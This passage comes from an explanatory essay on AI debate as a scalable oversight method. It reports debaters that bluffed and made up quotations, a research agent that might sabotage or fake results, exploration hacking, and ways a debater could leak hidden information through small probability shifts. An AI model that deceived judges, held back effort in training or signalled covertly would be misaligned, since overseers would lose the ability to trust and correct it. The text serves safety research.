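Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that weakening the judge made the problem worse. When they stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff, making up quotations from Alice's solution and accusing her of misreading the question. A verified-quotation tool like the one in the story experiments would have caught the false quotations. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their debaters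 were not being trained, and most had less to gain from exposing a bluff.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) also tried critics that did not learn, and found that these did no better than having no critic. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's result. The most likely explanation is the amount of optimization, since Alice had a whole training run to find a fixed critic's weak points. The question is open because the DeepMind researchers reported their finding only as a preliminary result.

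Another of their tests suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. They rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob could learn to recognise which solutions were right, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

The theory of debate assumes that a dispute is narrowed step by step, but none of these training games works that way. The judge reads a solution and perhaps a critique and a reply, then decides whether the final answer is right. An error in Alice's reasoning doesn't prove her answer wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the whole problem. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to the theory by training language models to play a prover-estimator game on long texts with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but in their subtitle they still describe the study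 as one of "incentive misalignment".

### Debates that quote a learned model

None of these experiments combined debate with a learned readable model. The story debates come closest, because the dispute is settled by a long text that the judge cannot read in full, and debaters find the relevant lines. These debates show that people can judge well from a few trustworthy quotations, and debaters would quote from *z* in the same way.

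But the experimenters supplied the story, and the events in a work of fiction are whatever its text describes, so nobody had to learn the story from data or ask whether it was plausible. Other researchers have learned readable text from data, as Biddulph and Carroll did with their prompts, but they did not give it to debaters to quote. Therefore, no experiment described here tests a dispute like the one over energy and forces, which a single entry in *z* was supposed to settle.

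## What else must hold before the outcome of a debate can be trusted?

In the training experiments, some critics learned to win by bullying the judge or inventing quotations. The theorems exclude such behavior by treating human judgment as an oracle. They prove that a short debate matches a full computation that consults the same oracle, but not that the oracle's answers are right, that training will produce debaters who play well, or that the remaining errors will do little harm.

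### Mistakes a debater can look for

Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer of 25 people is wrong about four times in 10,000. Random mistakes also favour neither debater, so they tend to cancel out over many rounds of training.

Asking more people doesn't help when most of them share the same mistake, and a debater can learn where the shared mistakes are. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of questions. If debates ended at random questions, 1% of the verdicts would be wrong. But an argument that breaks down into 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of including at least one that people get wrong, and a dishonest debater gains by leading the debate to that question. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed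 to show benefits from a simple oversight method, and they warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

Developers can look for mistakes that human judges share by running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the developers know the answers. Judges may still make other mistakes in subjects where nobody can check the answers. The model that imitates the human judges could also add errors, or even misreport their judgments to help the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests using a judge model too weak to deceive anyone, since the model only has to match human judgments.

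The theorems hold whatever answers the oracle gives, a property complexity theorists call relativizing. Let *M* be the full computation, which follows every branch of the argument, and let *H* be the oracle, which here is the people *M* consults. The theorems show that the debate reproduces *M*(*H*), the result *M* reaches using *H*'s answers, so if those answers are wrong, the debate may reproduce a wrong result.

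IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when the computation consults a black box. Neither does MIP = NEXP, in which a fast checker questions two provers who cooperate but can't communicate. Debate with cross-examination can still decide every problem in NEXP when the computation consults a black box. But even with a theorem that relativizes, we need a separate argument that *M*(*H*) is safe.

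### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable, and he may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any other answer. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any set of answers that small, including the ones people get wrong.

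The classifier would be too large to write out, so the rules use a saved copy of Bob, as cross-examination does. The copy, Cliff, decides whether to reject each question and forgets it before seeing the next. A test on random questions checks that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to distrust, and this could be very hard. Irving was not sure how to let him decide during the debate instead.

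In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which would show how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little, but that would set ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

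Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's rejections. Questions about Bali's weather are a tiny share of all the questions people could face, so with ε at 1%, Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would lose even with evidence from fifty weather stations. Wei Dai's own example was questions about whether a computer program ever stops. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

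How often people are right also depends on which questions developers count. People may be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters may steer almost every debate to strange questions within the other 1%. Developers could instead count the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which they can observe. But they would then have to assume, with little experience to go on, that people are right about 99% of those.

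A more cautious system would give no answer when a debate reached questions too different from the ones people handle well. It may be easier to show that a question is beyond people's competence than to answer it. Physicists, for example, noticed where Newton's theory failed before they had relativity to replace it. But a system that sometimes gives no answer is less useful, and developers may be tempted to replace it with one that always answers.

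### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's sketch of one is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

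The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

Theorems about debate mainly support the claim that an agent that plays well is usually right, and they support it only for questions with stable arguments and good judges. The sketch notes two more gaps in that claim. First, some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, as in the dispute over energy and forces, so a debate that relies on reasoning alone can't establish them. Second, the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which has no cross-examination, so a dishonest prover could change the meaning of a word between sub-claims, as the debater did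 with "the iceberg". This second gap could let a false answer win, while the first only makes the agent less useful.

### Objections that Bob never raises

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Suppose Bob knows of a flaw in Alice's answer but would mention it only once in a million debates. In 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never mentions it and so never gets the reward that would teach him to mention it more often.

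Bob's failure to try the objection might be accidental, but a model might also avoid a well-rewarded strategy on purpose to stop training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model whose goal is to get false results accepted, Bob's silence advances that goal. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that models trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way can do so, and that simple forms of the behaviour are detectable.

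The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't giving up much reward. Developers would only have to compare the reward a model earns with the reward it could earn, without deciding whether it is "scheming", which is hard to define. For example, they could keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Bob began to win many more debates, it had been earning less reward than it could. They could also have a trusted model write many arguments and pick the best, which would give a minimum standard for what a debater should be able to achieve.

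Neither test gives a strong guarantee. Further training proves little if Bob is the one holding back, and a weaker trusted model may not find the arguments that a stronger one is hiding. In the hardest cases, finding out what a model is hiding may be about as difficult as aligning it. If Bob knew a long password that the judge could check, he could win by stating it, but random attempts would almost never reveal that he knew it. The sketch covers only systems that are not extremely superhuman and describes the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap.

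### Errors that people can afford

Even an agent that behaved well in training may behave differently in use, either because the questions have changed or because it behaved well only to avoid being modified. The sketch deals with this through online training, which continues while the agent is in use. Developers use debates to evaluate all of the agent's actions and retrain it at regular intervals.

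Online training protects people only if they can afford the errors that happen before the next update. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

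ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose *k* is 10 and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions, the total loss is at most 1,000ρ, an average of 0.1ρ per decision. After a million, it is at most 10,000ρ, an average of 0.01ρ. The average loss keeps falling because the system learns from its errors. But if one decision could destroy a city, ρ is the value of the city, and even a total loss of 1ρ is unacceptable. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for them.

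This bound assumes that the reward is always right. If debate leaves the agent wrong in a share ε′ of cases, the agent can lose up to about ρε′*T* more. With ε′ at 1%, this can add about 10,000ρ after a million decisions, as much as the loss from learning. After 100 million decisions it can add about a million ρ, ten times the loss from learning by then. More training of the same kind doesn't remove this loss, because the agent is still learning from the same flawed verdicts.

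The sketch assumes that every error by the research agent does as much harm as possible, so the risk depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, that is ten bad actions, too few for a plan that needs fifty. But an average of 0.1% across runs could mean that one run in a thousand consists entirely of bad actions. Retraining during a run should limit this, as long as the agent can't disable the retraining.

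The finished paper must also win several separate debates. If each debate has an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, about one false paper in a thousand will get through ten debates. But if a false paper exploits a mistake that the judge makes every time, it will win all ten.

Even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world gradually if people couldn't understand the steps. For cases where a single action could be disastrous, the sketch suggests evaluating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. This would reduce the risk but not remove it.

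### The rare disastrous answer

Imitative generalization has the same limit. Christiano conceded to Kokotajlo that training the final model on a random sample of D′ controls only the average quality of its answers, and that a catastrophic answer may be too rare to appear in training.

Checking more answers rules out rare failures, but only slowly. To be 95% confident that catastrophic answers are rarer than one in ten million, people would have to check about 30 million answers and find no catastrophic ones. Even then, the model could still give catastrophic answers at a lower rate.

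This hardly matters for dog breeds, because a wrong label does almost no harm and developers can keep checking and retraining. If D′ instead contains questions about which dams are about to fail, one wrong answer could lead to thousands of deaths. Developers could use *z* to search for wrong answers, but they would have no assurance about questions the search doesn't reach.

A model that helps to write *z* could also deliberately leave out a lesson. Developers can check for this by training an ordinary network on D. If people using *z* predict D much worse than the network does, *z* is probably missing something. This comparison would not reveal a missing lesson that matters only for D′.

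### What a correct argument can give away

A debater can also misuse a debate that reaches the right verdict, because it can usually choose among many correct things to say. *Unexploitable search* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked.

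*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how much a debater can reveal about a question the judge didn't ask. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. If she has to find any one marked item in a long list, she can favour the first half to signal "yes" and the second half to signal "no", and all her answers will still be correct.

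Their theorem is about the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. At each step, Alice states a probability, and a random draw with that probability produces the next entry in the transcript. Alice can only estimate the probabilities, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. This allows her to raise each probability by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true and lower it by Δ if the fact is false.

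Coin tosses illustrate how this reveals the fact. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time if the fact is true and 49% if it is false. One toss gives almost no evidence of which is the case. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,100 if the fact is true and 4,900 if it is false, with a standard deviation of about 50. Someone who guesses from the number of heads will be right about 98% of the time.

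If Alice shifts each probability by Δ, the information disclosed over *T* steps of the debate grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* before it levels off. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150 times the sensitivity limit *K*. If *K* is 1, Δ can be up to about 1/2,400, and at that size Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* reaches 1 after about six million steps. A short debate would therefore disclose very little in this way.

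Alice is not strictly honest in this proof, because she deliberately misstates her probabilities by an amount too small for the rules to penalize. The bridge and list examples show the problem more clearly because she says nothing false in them. Disclosure isn't always harmful, and the judge might be glad to learn about the maintenance. It is harmful if the information is confidential, if it helps another AI system misbehave, or if Alice chooses what to disclose in order to manipulate the judge. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, not whether it does harm.

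One proposed partial remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps. Each shift is too small to prove by itself, but the judge can detect many shifts in the same direction. If *K* is 1 and *W* is 10,000, an Alice who uses shifts of 1/15,000 now wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The method becomes less efficient because the judge has to check many steps instead of one. Alice might also avoid detection by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a prearranged pattern.

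Developers could instead try to make Alice's choices random, since a random choice among equally good answers can't carry a message. *Unexploitable search* proposes a game in which Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some answers as bad, and Alice then gives an answer. She wins if the classifier doesn't label it bad. Otherwise, Bob wins only if he can give an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled bad. Alice doesn't know which answers the classifier will label bad, so she does best by varying hers.

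The proposal's first goal is only to keep the probability of a harmful answer at or below one half. It assumes that every harmful answer has a similar harmless one that scores about as well. A commenter saw no way to get from one half to nearly zero, and preferred to penalize answers that a careful person would be unlikely to give. The reply was that this penalty would limit the system to human ability and require a supply of capable people. Varied answers would also make it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden goal across many questions, which is the main danger when people can tolerate single errors.

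The same commenter argued that ordinary debate could handle the research adviser case. If the researchers would recognise the overlooked problem once someone pointed it out, a critic could earn reward by mentioning it. The remaining risk is that the critic stays silent. Randomness would matter most for flaws so subtle that people couldn't recognise them even after the best possible explanation.
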